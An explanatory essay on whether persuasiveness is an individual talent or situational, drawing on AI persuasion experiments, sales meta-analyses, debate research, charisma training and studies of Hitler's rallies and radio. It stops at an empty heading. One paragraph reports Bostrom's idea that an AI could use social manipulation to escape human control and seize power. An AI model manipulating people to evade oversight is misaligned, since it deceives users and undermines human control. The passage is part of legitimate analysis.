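# Is persuasiveness an individual talent that can grow without limit, or a product of the social situation?

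## What does it mean to call persuasiveness a talent or a social process?

Persuasiveness is the capacity to change what other people think or do by communicating with them. In everyday speech, people treat it as a personal trait, as when they say "she is persuasive." Historians and social scientists have argued for nearly two centuries over whether this is right, since the same speaker may persuade one audience and fail to persuade the next with the same words. The argument took on practical importance once AI systems began to hold persuasive conversations. A much more capable machine could be much more persuasive if persuasive power lies in the persuader, but extra capability may add little if that power comes mostly from audiences, relationships and timing.

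On the *talent view*, persuasiveness is mainly a property of the persuader that holds across settings and can be increased. The view is plausible because people differ in how much they know, how well they listen and how well they spot the worry holding a listener back, and someone better at these things should do better with almost any listener. Admirers of Lyndon Johnson, who spent years winning over American senators one at a time before he became president, credit him with this kind of talent.

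The *situational view* holds that persuasion depends mainly on audience, relationships, timing, channel and institutions. Its defenders point out that hypnotists work on people who want to be hypnotised, that salespeople do well by finding customers who already need the product, and that politicians who rose in one crisis have seldom done so again in a different country or decade. They can grant that some people speak better than others, but they doubt that this explains much of who ends up convinced.

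### What counts as persuasion

Much of what Johnson did with senators was trading favours, which is one reason to define persuasion first. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in roughly defining persuasion as intentional influence on someone's attitudes or behaviour without coercion, force or manipulation.

Suppose an employer wants a worker to move to another city. If she threatens to dismiss him for staying, she is coercing him by making refusal worse for him. If she offers him a higher salary, she is trading with him by making acceptance more rewarding. If she tells him that the schools there are better, she is persuading him by changing what he believes about his options while leaving the options as they were. If she knows the schools are in fact worse, she is manipulating him.

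Persuasion is hardest to distinguish from manipulation. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), writing about generative AI, distinguish them by method. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. The philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas give a stricter definition, which McKenna also reports. A persuader rationally persuades a listener only if the persuader intentionally brings about the new attitude solely by giving reasons, and the listener adopts it through recognising some of those reasons. Few real conversations would clearly meet this definition. Opinion ratings taken before and after a conversation also don't show how the change came about, so a published persuasive effect may include some manipulation.

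Intent is another difficulty in defining persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves it out, defining AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 was checking the company's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language and came to believe that it was sentient. Google had not intended to convince him of this. In most experiments intent isn't an issue, because the researchers tell the persuader, human or machine, what to argue for.

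### How researchers measure it

The basic quantity is the *persuasive effect*, the average change in a listener's attitude or behaviour that an attempt to persuade causes, compared with a control group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for AI systems and several groups of human persuaders. Each listener rated a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation, using three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software randomly assigned the listener to talk with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

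In an invented example, both groups start at an average of 40. The listeners who met a persuader finish at 52, and the control group finishes at 43. The persuasive effect is 9 percentage points (pp), because people who heard no argument also rose by 3. A percentage point here is one point on the 0–100 scale, so a rise from 40 to 49 is 9 pp, although it is also a 22.5 percent increase. In a real study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary online workers recruited as persuaders had an effect of 4.7 pp.

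Random assignment is the most important part of the design. Without it, persuaders would talk to whoever was willing, and a fundraiser on a generous street would look gifted. Listeners differ in *audience readiness*, meaning how far their beliefs, needs or circumstances already dispose them to accept what the persuader urges. Random assignment makes readiness roughly equal across the groups, though some chance differences may remain.

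Random assignment also prevents persuaders from choosing the right listener at the right moment, which may be a large part of what successful persuaders are good at and which people who hold the talent view might want to count. The champion debaters in the 2026 experiments could vote on which issues to argue, but they could not choose their audience. A laboratory effect therefore measures skill within a conversation. Some of the dispute is over whether to call skill at choosing conversations a talent or to credit the situation the persuader found, which is partly a choice of words.

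Any such number is also an average, so 5 percentage points could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that one listener in ten shifted by 50 points. It also depends on when and what the researchers measure. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their listeners again five to ten months later, most of the effect had gone. According to Burtell and Woodside, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues distinguished opinions, which are a person's usual answers to specific questions, from attitudes, which are a person's inclination to approach or avoid something. By that standard a 0–100 rating is an opinion, although most researchers now call it an attitude. Behaviour has to be measured separately. In one of the 2026 experiments, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, so one percentage point was one penny.

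### Where the dispute comes from

The debate is older than any of these measurements. In lectures of 1840, the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle presented world history as essentially the history of great men. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer replied that society must form a great man before he can change it. William James mostly disagreed with Spencer in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), arguing that communities change through the accumulated examples and decisions of individuals. He compared explaining this change by "the environment" to explaining a man's fatal slip on an icy doorstep by the fact that he had once dined at a table of thirteen. The dinner may be remotely connected to the fall, but knowing about the ice is more useful for preventing another.

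James then conceded that the environment acts on great men as natural selection acts on variations in animals. It keeps some and rejects others, but doesn't produce them. "Not every 'man' fits every 'hour,'" he wrote. He thought Cromwell and Napoleon needed their revolutions, Grant needed his civil war, and John Stuart Mill would have died unknown in the tenth century. He added that earlier geniuses change the community and so determine which later ones will fit. This position is more interesting than Carlyle's or Spencer's because it makes influence depend on a match between person and moment. But James's evidence is weak, because he picked his cases after the fact, nobody can rerun German history without Bismarck, and kings and generals influence people by giving orders as well as by persuading them. The sociologist Max Weber later contributed to the same argument by treating charisma as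 something followers confer on a leader.

In 1953 Hovland and his colleagues listed four factors that affect whether persuasion works, as summarized by Burtell and Woodside: the communicator, the content of the message, the predispositions of the audience, and how long the response lasts. Later textbooks usually list source, message, channel and receiver. The persuader is only one factor in each list, and even that factor is partly external to the person. Hovland's group included trustworthiness, affiliations and the ability to offer incentives such as money under "communicator". Trust comes from listeners, and one audience may trust a speaker whom another does not. Offering money would count as trade under the definition above. A finding that "the source matters" is therefore poor evidence that persuasiveness is an individual talent.

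The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the talent view much further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists his six "superpowers" that an AI system might use to take control of the world. One was social manipulation, which the system could use to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. An ability counted as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Other writers use *superpersuasion* for persuasion well beyond what the best humans achieve, but they disagree about how far beyond, and about whether threats, bribes and deception count. The definition matters because a system that can bribe and lie has more ways to influence people than one that can only argue.

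The same summary includes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis replied that brains had grown far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the relation were more like an elephant's to a mouse.

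### Four claims inside the talent view

People who argue about talent often run together several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Differences between persuaders are stable over time. Whoever does better this year will tend to do better next year.
2. The differences hold across settings. Whoever does better on the doorstep will also do better in a text chat, on another issue, with another kind of listener.
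3. The differences are large beside the effects of the situation.
4. Persuasiveness can grow without limit, or at least far past anything humans have shown.

Stable differences in persuasiveness need not be general. A salesman may outsell his colleagues every year for twenty years in one shop and be useless anywhere else. Differences might also be stable and general but tiny.

How large the differences between persuaders look depends on who is in the sample. Among a hundred similar canvassers, the gap between the best and the worst may look trivial compared with the gap between a friendly street and a hostile one. Adding one who can't speak the local language makes the differences between canvassers look enormous. So if humans differ little in persuasiveness, it may be because they are much alike in whatever ability matters, and an AI system might not be like them.

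A talent is fixed if a given persuader keeps the same amount of it, and it scales if some other mind could have far more. Adult height is fixed and scales very little, whereas computer memory is fixed in a given machine but can be doubled in the next. Evidence that the same people are the most persuasive every year therefore doesn't show how much better another mind could be. That depends on whether persuasion has a *skill ceiling*, a level beyond which more ability brings little or no better result. A talent can also grow without becoming more general. Chess programs improved far beyond every human player and became no better at negotiating, and an AI system might get steadily better at selling one product to one kind of customer without improving at anything else.

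### A simple model

A short equation keeps these claims apart:

effect = average + persuader + setting + (persuader × setting) + noise

The average is taken over all persuaders and settings. The persuader term is how far one persuader's results are above or below that average across all settings, and the setting term is how far the results in one setting are above or below it across all persuaders. The interaction, persuader × setting, is any further gain or loss specific to one persuader in one setting. Noise is chance variation between individual conversations. "Setting" can mean the issue, the audience, the channel, the date or the persuader's relationship with the listener.

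Take two persuaders in two settings, with invented effects in percentage points and the noise left out.

| | Doorstep | Text chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Persuader B | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Both persuaders average 7, so both persuader terms are zero. The doorstep is slightly easier than chat (an average of 8 against 6), which gives setting terms of +1 and −1. The rest is interaction. A gains 4 points on the doorstep and loses 4 in chat, and B does the reverse, so we can't use a single number to decide which of them is more persuasive. They tie only because the average weights the two settings equally. If nine in ten conversations took place on doorsteps and neither persuader changed, A would average 11 and B 4.6.

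Now let A and B swap their scores in the text chat.

| | Doorstep | Text chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Persuader B | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The overall average is still 7 and the setting terms are still +1 and −1, but the persuader terms are now +4 and −4, and the interaction is zero. One number per persuader is therefore correct in both settings. Such a number is an *endogenous scalar*, a single figure within the persuader that measures how persuasive he, she or it is in any setting. The strong talent view is true only in a world like this one. James's remark about men and hours describes a world like the earlier table.

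Real cases can fall in between, with one side always ahead but by varying amounts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems were more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. A single number for persuasiveness would rank the two sides correctly on these issues but predict the margin badly.

In the equation, stability means that the persuader term comes out the same on a second measurement. Generality means that the interaction is small compared with the persuader term, and size means that persuader terms vary a lot compared with setting terms. The equation describes only the persuaders in the sample, not ones that have yet to be built, so it doesn't cover the claim about limitless growth. It also leaves out *reach*, meaning how many people are exposed to an attempt to persuade and how often. Total influence is roughly effect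 multiplied by reach, so a dull speaker with a television channel can have more influence than a brilliant one on a street corner.

To estimate the interaction between persuader and setting, a study must observe the same persuaders repeatedly in several settings, and few studies do. The main statistical model in the 2026 experiments has a term for the persuader and a term for the issue, but none for their interaction. A debater who was superb on one issue and poor on another would appear average in this model, and the remaining variation would be counted as noise.

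Noise is a serious problem even for the persuader term. The 132 ordinary workers held 1,108 conversations, or about eight each. If the shifts of individual listeners scatter around a persuader's true effect with a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure), an average over eight conversations has a standard error of 20/√8, or about 7 points. Two equally good persuaders could easily look 10 points apart. Researchers therefore have to subtract the scatter that chance alone would produce from the observed spread to estimate the *between-persuader spread*, the standard deviation of true persuasive effects among persuaders who face comparable listeners under the same conditions.

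## How much do human persuaders differ from one another?

Employers hiring a sales force would like to know how much persuaders differ, and research on what makes a good salesperson goes back to at least 1918. Debating and leadership training have also produced evidence. In most of this research, the persuaders did not face comparable listeners under the same conditions, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much they differ. It is still relevant to the talent view's first two claims, that differences between persuaders last over time and hold across settings.

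### Salespeople

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (1998), Vinchur and three colleagues pooled studies of who does well in sales jobs. They analyzed supervisors' ratings and objective sales records separately, and the results were quite different. The figures below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9 percent.

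| Predictor | Supervisors' ratings | Objective sales |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (part of conscientiousness) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Potency (part of extraversion) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| General cognitive ability | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.26 | −0.06 |

Achievement, the striving side of conscientiousness, predicts actual sales best. A striving salesperson may persuade each customer more effectively, or may just call on more customers. Potency, which is closer to the popular picture of the born salesman, is associated with about 7 percent of the variation in sales.

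Supervisors rated more intelligent salespeople more highly, but those salespeople hardly sold more than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that persuasive power grows with intelligence, though it comes only from people who already had sales jobs and who probably didn't differ hugely in intelligence. The website Business Psychology - Latest Findings suggests that intelligent and older salespeople may have mentored younger colleagues, which would have raised the colleagues' sales instead of their own. Or they may have been better at persuading their supervisors than their customers.

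Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal (2010) published a larger meta-analysis, *Drivers of sales performance*. They combined 268 studies from 1982 to 2008, covering 79,747 salespeople, and sorted the possible causes of good performance into 18 categories. Selling-related knowledge, which includes knowing the product and the customers and being able to classify prospects, had the strongest correlation with performance, at 0.28. Adaptiveness, or how far salespeople change their approach between customers or during a conversation, came next at 0.27. Interpersonal skills such as communicating and presenting had a correlation of 0.24, and broad personality traits such as extraversion only 0.06. Cognitive ability had a higher correlation than in the earlier analysis, at 0.23, but that figure rests on only 12 correlations and mixes supervisors' ratings with sales records.

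I'd expect knowledge to be stable from year to year, but much of it is tied to a product and a type of customer.

A salesman who moves from insurance to tractors needs mostly new knowledge. Adaptiveness looks more like a general talent, because a person who reads one kind of customer well might read other kinds well too. But a meta-analysis of this sort doesn't follow the same people from one product or employer to another, so it can't show whether this ability carries over.

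Verbeke and colleagues report that five factors (knowledge, adaptiveness, cognitive ability, engagement with the work and clarity about what the job requires) account for 32 percent of the variation in sales performance. This is probably too high, because it is the sum of the five squared correlations with sales performance, which would be right only if the factors were unrelated. In their data, cognitive ability has a correlation of 0.41 with both knowledge and adaptiveness. Adjusting for the overlaps they report lowers the figure to about 17 percent.

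That leaves more than 80 percent unexplained, and the direct evidence for attributing all of it to the situation is weak. The external environment, such as competition and customers' incomes, correlated only 0.12 with performance, and even less strongly in studies that used objective sales data. Firms may partly hide the effect of territory by giving their salespeople comparable districts, but the unexplained part also includes luck and personal qualities that nobody measured.

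Sceptics about persuasive talent sometimes claim that, above a fairly low level of talent, sales success depends mostly on finding the right audience and making many attempts. None of the 18 categories measures the number of attempts. The nearest is the choice to put in and sustain effort, with a correlation of 0.20. The omission matters because total sales equal attempts multiplied by success rate. Suppose one salesperson makes 400 calls and sells to 5 percent of the people she reaches, while another makes 200 calls and sells to 8 percent. The first makes 20 sales and the second makes 16, so the less persuasive salesperson sells more.

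Some evidence suggests that how well a person persuades depends on how their traits and skills fit the setting. Verbeke and colleagues found that personality traits were more strongly related to sales performance when performance meant closing transactions than when it meant building long relationships with customers. Interpersonal skills showed the reverse pattern. Sustained effort mattered more in selling to consumers than to businesses. The best person for one sales job may therefore not be the best for another, although these comparisons are between studies, not between the same people in two jobs.

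Sales records cover many customers, so much of the luck averages out, but the advantage of a good territory remains. Someone who keeps a rich district for ten years will look reliably gifted throughout, and only moving salespeople between districts would show how much of the record was due to the district.

### Debaters

Competitive debate removes some of these difficulties. At a typical university tournament, the organisers set the motions and assign the sides, so nobody can build a record by always arguing for the popular position. Judges rank the teams in each round and score the individual speakers. Teams with similar records then debate each other, so the strongest have to beat strong opponents to stay at the top of the standings.

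But debate judges decide who argued better, and they are supposed to leave their own opinions out of it. A judge can award the debate to the side in favour of a wealth tax and remain as opposed to the tax as before, in which case the persuasive effect on the judge is zero. Judges also take notes, follow every argument to the end and know the conventions of debating, whereas ordinary listeners may lose interest or resent being argued with. And a win is measured against an opponent's performance, not against hearing no argument at all, which is the baseline for a persuasive effect. Even a perfectly stable ranking of debaters would therefore establish only that some people are consistently better at winning debates. The champions in the 2026 experiments had a different task, which was to persuade ordinary listeners.

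Oxford-style debates come closer to measuring persuasion. In the format Niemiec (2022) describes in *Oxford-style Debates in Telecommunication and Computer Science Education*, two teams take turns speaking for and against a motion, usually for five minutes a speaker, and opponents may interrupt briefly. The audience or a panel of judges decides the result. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied debates decided by audience votes, in a setup that separates the effect of the debate from the audience's prior leaning. They found that the way ideas passed between the two sides helped to predict which side would win the audience over.

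This is evidence that what happens in a debate affects its outcome, contrary to the most extreme situational view. It is weaker evidence for individual talent, because the flow of ideas depends on both sides, and a speaker who answers one opponent brilliantly may get no openings from the next. Researchers have to follow the same speakers through many debates to find out how much of a win is due to the speaker.

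*Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) reports that Luu, Tan and Smith (2019) estimated each online debater's skill from the text of their past debates, and that the estimate helped predict who would convince the audience. Earlier writing would not predict later success if debaters differed only by luck, so the result supports the claim that differences last, at least within one activity. It does not show whether a good online debater would also do well at persuading people at their front doors.

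Persuasion also depends on the audience's beliefs. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) lists studies going back to 1979 in which listeners' prior beliefs affected how they interpreted arguments and how persuasive they found them. Durmus and Cardie (2018) used prior beliefs to help predict persuasiveness in debates. A debater who often argues before sympathetic audiences will convince more people than an equally able debater who doesn't, so a fair estimate of skill has to account for how receptive the audience already was.

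The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView offers a more direct record of changed minds. According to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), a user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning, and others argue against it. If someone changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta symbol and explains what changed, so the listener rather than a judge decides whether persuasion took place.

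Tan and colleagues found in *Winning Arguments* (2016) that, in discussions on this forum, both the wording of an argument and the course of the exchange were associated with whether the poster changed his or her mind. The forum is unusually favourable to persuasion, since posters have accepted that their view may be flawed and have invited criticism. Challengers also choose which posts to answer, so a high success rate may come from arguing well or from spotting people who are about to change their minds. A raw count of deltas also favours people who post a lot.

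### Can people learn charisma?

Many people who call someone a born persuader are thinking of charisma. *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti, 2011) breaks it down into twelve tactics that a person could practise. Nine are verbal, including metaphors, stories, contrasts, lists, rhetorical questions and expressions of moral conviction. The other three are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice.

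In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company either to training or to a control group that received it later. The trained managers attended a five-hour workshop with film scenes and practice speeches, read a report on how colleagues saw them, and discussed a written plan for improvement with the trainer for about an hour. Around ten colleagues rated each manager's charisma a month before the workshop and three months after. On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained managers rose from 2.45 to 3.00 and the control group from 2.49 to 2.89, so the training added about 0.15 points. The researchers had changed the response scale between the two surveys, which may explain part of the rise in both groups.

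In the second experiment, 41 business students gave a speech, received training and gave the speech again six weeks later, and 135 independent assessors rated the recordings. The experiment had no control group, so the researchers used ratings of general communication skill to adjust for ordinary practice. Across the two experiments, training raised charisma ratings by an average of 0.62 standard deviations. According to a summary in The Psychologist, speeches with more of the tactics earned higher ratings for trust, competence and influence, but inexperienced speakers who overdo them can lapse into self-parody.

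These are respectable effects on how people see a speaker, but they are not persuasive effects as defined earlier, because the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's opinion on an issue had changed. Colleagues who agree that a manager "is able to easily influence others" are reporting an impression of him. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Klüser and colleagues in 2026, and classifies the result as mixed. Trained leaders again used more of the tactics, and followers generally rated them more highly, but not on every measure.

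In the Swiss data, managers' average charisma ratings before and after the workshop had a correlation of 0.87, but probably only part of that stability reflects a lasting quality of the manager. Colleagues disagreed a great deal about the same manager, and only about 15 percent of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between managers. With ten raters each and agreement this weak, the two averages should have had a correlation of roughly 0.6 if the second set of raters had been entirely new. The rest of the stability probably came from colleagues who answered both times and kept their own opinion of the manager. If so, part of what lasted was a relationship between two particular people, which belongs in the interaction term, not the persuader term.

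Evidence that charismatic speech changes what people do is mixed. Antonakis and three other researchers ran a field experiment on paid work in a charitable setting and found that a charismatic speech raised workers' performance, as did performance-based pay. A later team repeated the test with 118 participants, using a video instead of a live speech. Performance pay worked again, but the speech had no detectable effect. A sample that small could easily have missed a modest effect, and the team also considered that the workers might have had too little in common with the people the charity helped. If charisma turns out to require a live setting or that common ground, it would be another talent that works only in the right conditions.

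### How much does the choice of message matter?

Lessons in persuasion often give advice about the message, such as telling a story, appealing to fear or mentioning the other side's case. Researchers have tested this kind of advice in thirty meta-analyses, which cover 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each compares two ways of presenting a message, such as with or without a story. The median advantage of the better version is a correlation of 0.10. If half of all listeners are convinced, this means the better version would convince about 55 in 100 and the worse one about 45.

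The advantage is also unreliable. Each comparison has a prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study will probably fall. The typical interval runs from −0.16 to 0.37, and 28 of the 30 intervals include both positive and negative values. A communicator who follows the advice will therefore sometimes do worse than one who ignores it. Printed stories, for instance, have a small average advantage of 0.055 over other printed messages, but the interval reaches down to −0.127. Accounting for the type of audience or topic does not make the effects much larger or much more consistent.

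These figures measure the difference between two versions of a message, so both versions could still be highly persuasive. The figures are evidence against the idea that great persuaders have learned techniques that work everywhere, but their implication for talent in general is less clear. When the better version varies so much from case to case, someone who could foresee which one would suit each listener would have a large advantage over someone who always used the version that works better on average. Adaptive salespeople may be doing a little of this. That advantage depends on whether the variation is predictable, and so far the obvious features of audiences and messages have predicted little of it. Subtler features that a good listener notices in conversation might predict more, but the experiments rarely recorded them.

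### Why a few conversations can mislead

Small samples distort the picture in two opposite directions. Take the earlier example of eight conversations per persuader and a scatter of 20 points among listeners, and suppose that the persuaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their observed averages is then

3² + 20²/8 = 9 + 50 = 59

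so the observed standard deviation is about 7.7 points. Anyone who takes this at face value will think that persuaders differ two and a half times as much as they really do. The apparent star is especially misleading. Among 132 such persuaders, the top scorer would typically appear about 20 points better than average, but the expected true advantage would be only about 3 points.

Now suppose the researcher tests the same persuaders again with eight new listeners each. True differences make up only 9/59 of the observed variance, so the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.15, even though persuasive skill is perfectly stable in this example. The same noise shrinks correlations between skill and anything else, such as intelligence or extraversion. Verbeke and colleagues corrected their correlations for unreliable measurement for this reason.

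A single coworker's rating is also an imprecise measure of a manager's behaviour. According to figures that Antonakis and colleagues cite, one rating from a boss or peer captures about 31 percent of the true variance in that behaviour, and one from a subordinate captures 17 percent. Six raters from different positions capture about 68 percent. To address this, Antonakis and colleagues used around ten raters per manager.

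The requirement is much heavier for conversations. With the assumed numbers, each persuader would need about 178 conversations per test to raise the correlation between two tests to 0.8. At 14 minutes each, that is more than 41 hours of talking per test. Testing generality would require the same people to do as much again in a second setting.

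## Do gifted speakers decide elections?

Election campaigns give a single speaker a far larger audience than any conversation experiment can recruit. Adolf Hitler is the hardest case for the situational view. His party took less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928 and more than 37 percent in July 1932. Between March 1927 and March 1933 he made 455 public appearances, with a combined attendance of at least 4.5 million. Several German states had banned him from speaking in public in the mid-1920s because they feared his effect on crowds. Many historians have credited the party's rise to his oratory and its other propaganda.

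### Hitler's speeches

*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) compares places Hitler visited with similar places he didn't. The party sent him mainly to populous areas, where Nazi support tended to grow more slowly, so a crude comparison of the Nazi vote in visited and unvisited places makes it look as if his speeches drove voters away.

They first estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties and towns was to get a visit by Hitler, based on the size of its electorate, earlier Nazi results, local party membership, distance to the nearest airfield, earlier visits by Hitler and appearances by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. A county counted as visited if its main town lay within ten kilometres of a rally. Where possible, they paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been almost equally likely to get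 a visit. They left out the immediate neighbours of visited counties, because residents might have travelled to hear him. They then estimated the effect of a visit by comparing how much the Nazi vote had risen since the previous election in the visited counties and in the counties paired with them.

The estimates below are in percentage points of all eligible voters. As a rough rule, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

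| Election | Effect of a visit | Standard error | Matched areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 150 |
| April 1932 (presidential runoff) | +1.2 | 0.5 | 52 |
| July 1932 | −2.3 | 0.9 | 320 |
| November 1932 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 168 |
| March 1933 | +0.5 | 0.7 | 72 |

Only the presidential runoff shows a clear gain. President Hindenburg won 49.5 percent of the vote in the first round to Hitler's 30.1 percent, then issued a decree limiting campaigning to the last six days. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances, up to five a day, while Hindenburg stayed out of the campaign. Hitler gained more than two million votes between the rounds but still lost.

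Selb and Munzert think the speeches worked this time because the campaign was short, intense and one-sided, which left little time for their effect to fade. That's plausible, but the April estimate rests on only 26 pairs of places. The July 1932 estimate is nearly twice as large in the opposite direction and is at least as unlikely to be due to chance. If imperfect matching explains the July result, it could have distorted the April one too.

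Speeches shortly before an election might still have worked better than earlier ones. The county figures for 1930 suggest that a rally in the final two weeks added 7.5 points, but that estimate uses only 16 counties. The more detailed municipal figures give 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.4. Selb and Munzert call their tests of timing inconclusive.

Not all of the rallies' effects came from persuasion. In 1930, turnout in visited areas fell by 2.4 points relative to the comparison areas, and the Communists seem to have suffered most. Selb and Munzert suspect that Nazi violence around the rallies frightened opponents into staying home.

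The comparison can also miss impressive persuasion. If 10,000 people attended a rally in a county with 100,000 eligible voters, and the speech won over one in ten attendees, the Nazi vote in the county would rise by only 1 percentage point. The 1930 comparison could easily miss an effect of that size, though the more precise one for November 1932 would probably detect it.

The comparison between visited and unvisited places also cannot measure anything that raised the Nazi vote equally in both, as Hitler's national fame, his decisions as party leader and the impression of energy his tours gave may have done. Selb and Munzert argue that the mass media spread little of his message before 1933, since the Nazis had hardly any access to radio and their national newspaper sold poorly. But they accept that the speeches may have raised money or attracted new members. Their result is therefore good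 evidence that adding a Hitler speech to the party's ordinary local campaign won few extra votes nearby, but much weaker evidence about how the party would have done without him.

Hitler's record is also hard for the strong talent view to explain. He was already an experienced speaker in 1928, when his party was a fringe group. By 1932, Germany had mass unemployment, and many voters had lost their attachment to the established parties. Selb and Munzert estimate that the party had also grown from roughly 30,000 members to more than 550,000, so the economy may not be the only reason for its rise.

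### Clubs and marches

In 2017, the economists Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth described another way the Nazi Party grew. They counted clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities and found that people joined the party faster where associations were denser. In towns one standard deviation above the average density, people joined at least 15 percent faster, and membership in turn predicted votes. Party members in choirs and sports clubs had many chances to recruit people who already knew and trusted them, and they didn't need to be gifted speakers to do it.

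This is a correlation, and towns with denser associations may have differed in other ways. The pattern did not hold in German states with more stable governments.

Detailed voting data from Hamburg suggest that Nazi street marches also raised the party's support on average, although support fell in some areas they passed through. If so, Nazi campaigning was not useless, but these gains came from organised crowds.

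### Speakers with a radio station or a state

A speaker can reach far more people by radio than in a hall. Selb and Munzert describe a 2015 study in which Maja Adena and colleagues compared estimated radio reception across Germany with the Nazi vote. Before 1933, when broadcasts mostly favoured the government, places with better reception gave the Nazis less support. Soon after the party took control of the stations, the relationship reversed.

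The transmitters hadn't moved, so the reversal is strong evidence that control of the channel mattered. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from Hitler's voice, the rest of the programming, or the silencing of his opponents. Adena and colleagues also found that anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had long been strong, and backfired where it had been weak. The same broadcast could therefore gain or lose support depending on how receptive its audience already was.

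A better case for individual talent comes from Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest whose radio programme attracted tens of millions of Americans in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but later turned against him. In 2021, the economist Tianyi Wang used differences in signal strength caused by the terrain to compare counties where Coughlin's broadcasts came in clearly with counties where they didn't. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points.

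That is a substantial effect for one broadcaster in a general election. The estimate compares counties that heard more of Coughlin with counties that heard less, so it measures the combined effect of his speaking and his access to radio. No one tested how an ordinary priest would have done in the same slot. But Coughlin built his enormous audience himself, and attracting listeners may be part of a persuader's talent. The situation still limited his influence. His broadcasts had more effect in counties with more Catholics, Roosevelt won in a landslide, and the candidate Coughlin backed took about 2 percent of the vote.

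Personal visits can also have lasting effects when the visitor runs the country. The economist Lydia Assouad studied the tours of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, by comparing cities before and after he came with cities he had not yet visited. After a visit, more parents gave their children names in the purified Turkish that his government was promoting. Naming a child is a serious commitment, and this result is a counterweight to the German one. But Atatürk arrived as head of state, with officials to appoint and local notables to win over, so he brought government power as well as his skill as a speaker.

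In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether leaders matter by studying those who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Such deaths happen at more or less random times, so changes in economic growth are unlikely to have caused them. They found that growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but found no clear effect in democracies. This is good evidence that individuals sometimes matter, but weak evidence about persuasion, because an autocrat can change an economy by giving orders.

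### Televised debates

Televised debates put the leading candidates side by side in front of millions of viewers, which should help a gifted speaker. Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, examined 56 of these debates as part of a study of 62 elections in ten countries. In their surveys, a new group of people said each day before an election how they intended to vote, and the same people said afterwards how they had voted.

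Sixty days before an election, 71 percent of people named the choice they would eventually make. That figure rose 17 points to 88 percent by the last day, when the other 12 percent still gave no answer or a different one. Depending on how many of that 12 percent really decided at the last minute, between 17 and 29 percent of voters made up their minds in the final two months. Plenty of people were therefore still open to persuasion. Their opinions on policy hardly moved, but their beliefs about the candidates and about which issues were most important did change.

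Le Pennec and Pons found no evidence that debates help voters decide. People questioned in the three days after a debate named their eventual choice 0.7 points less often than those questioned just before it. That difference is indistinguishable from no change, and Le Pennec and Pons can rule out an average rise of more than 0.5 points. Their measure would detect an effect even if one debate helped the government and the next helped the opposition, because both would bring voters closer to their final choice. They also found no effect among people who reported watching the debates.

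Debates may still cause brief swings. In one calculation, predicted vote shares moved about 1.4 points more per day after a debate than on the day itself, although they had also moved more on the day before it. Le Pennec and Pons also cite a laboratory experiment in which watching the last American presidential debate of 2004 immediately and strongly changed people's opinions of the candidates. A good performance can apparently impress viewers without deciding their vote.

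The researchers conclude that the news media, activists and other citizens probably influence voters more than the candidates do. They reach this conclusion mostly by elimination, since they did not measure the effect of those sources in the same way. Their method also can't measure how far speaking ability helped the candidates reach the debate. Most debaters have already beaten rivals inside their own parties, and a contest between two practised politicians may not show much about the gap between a good speaker and a poor one. Debates between parliamentary candidates in low-income democracies have had much larger effects on votes, perhaps because voters there had little other information.

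### Canvassers

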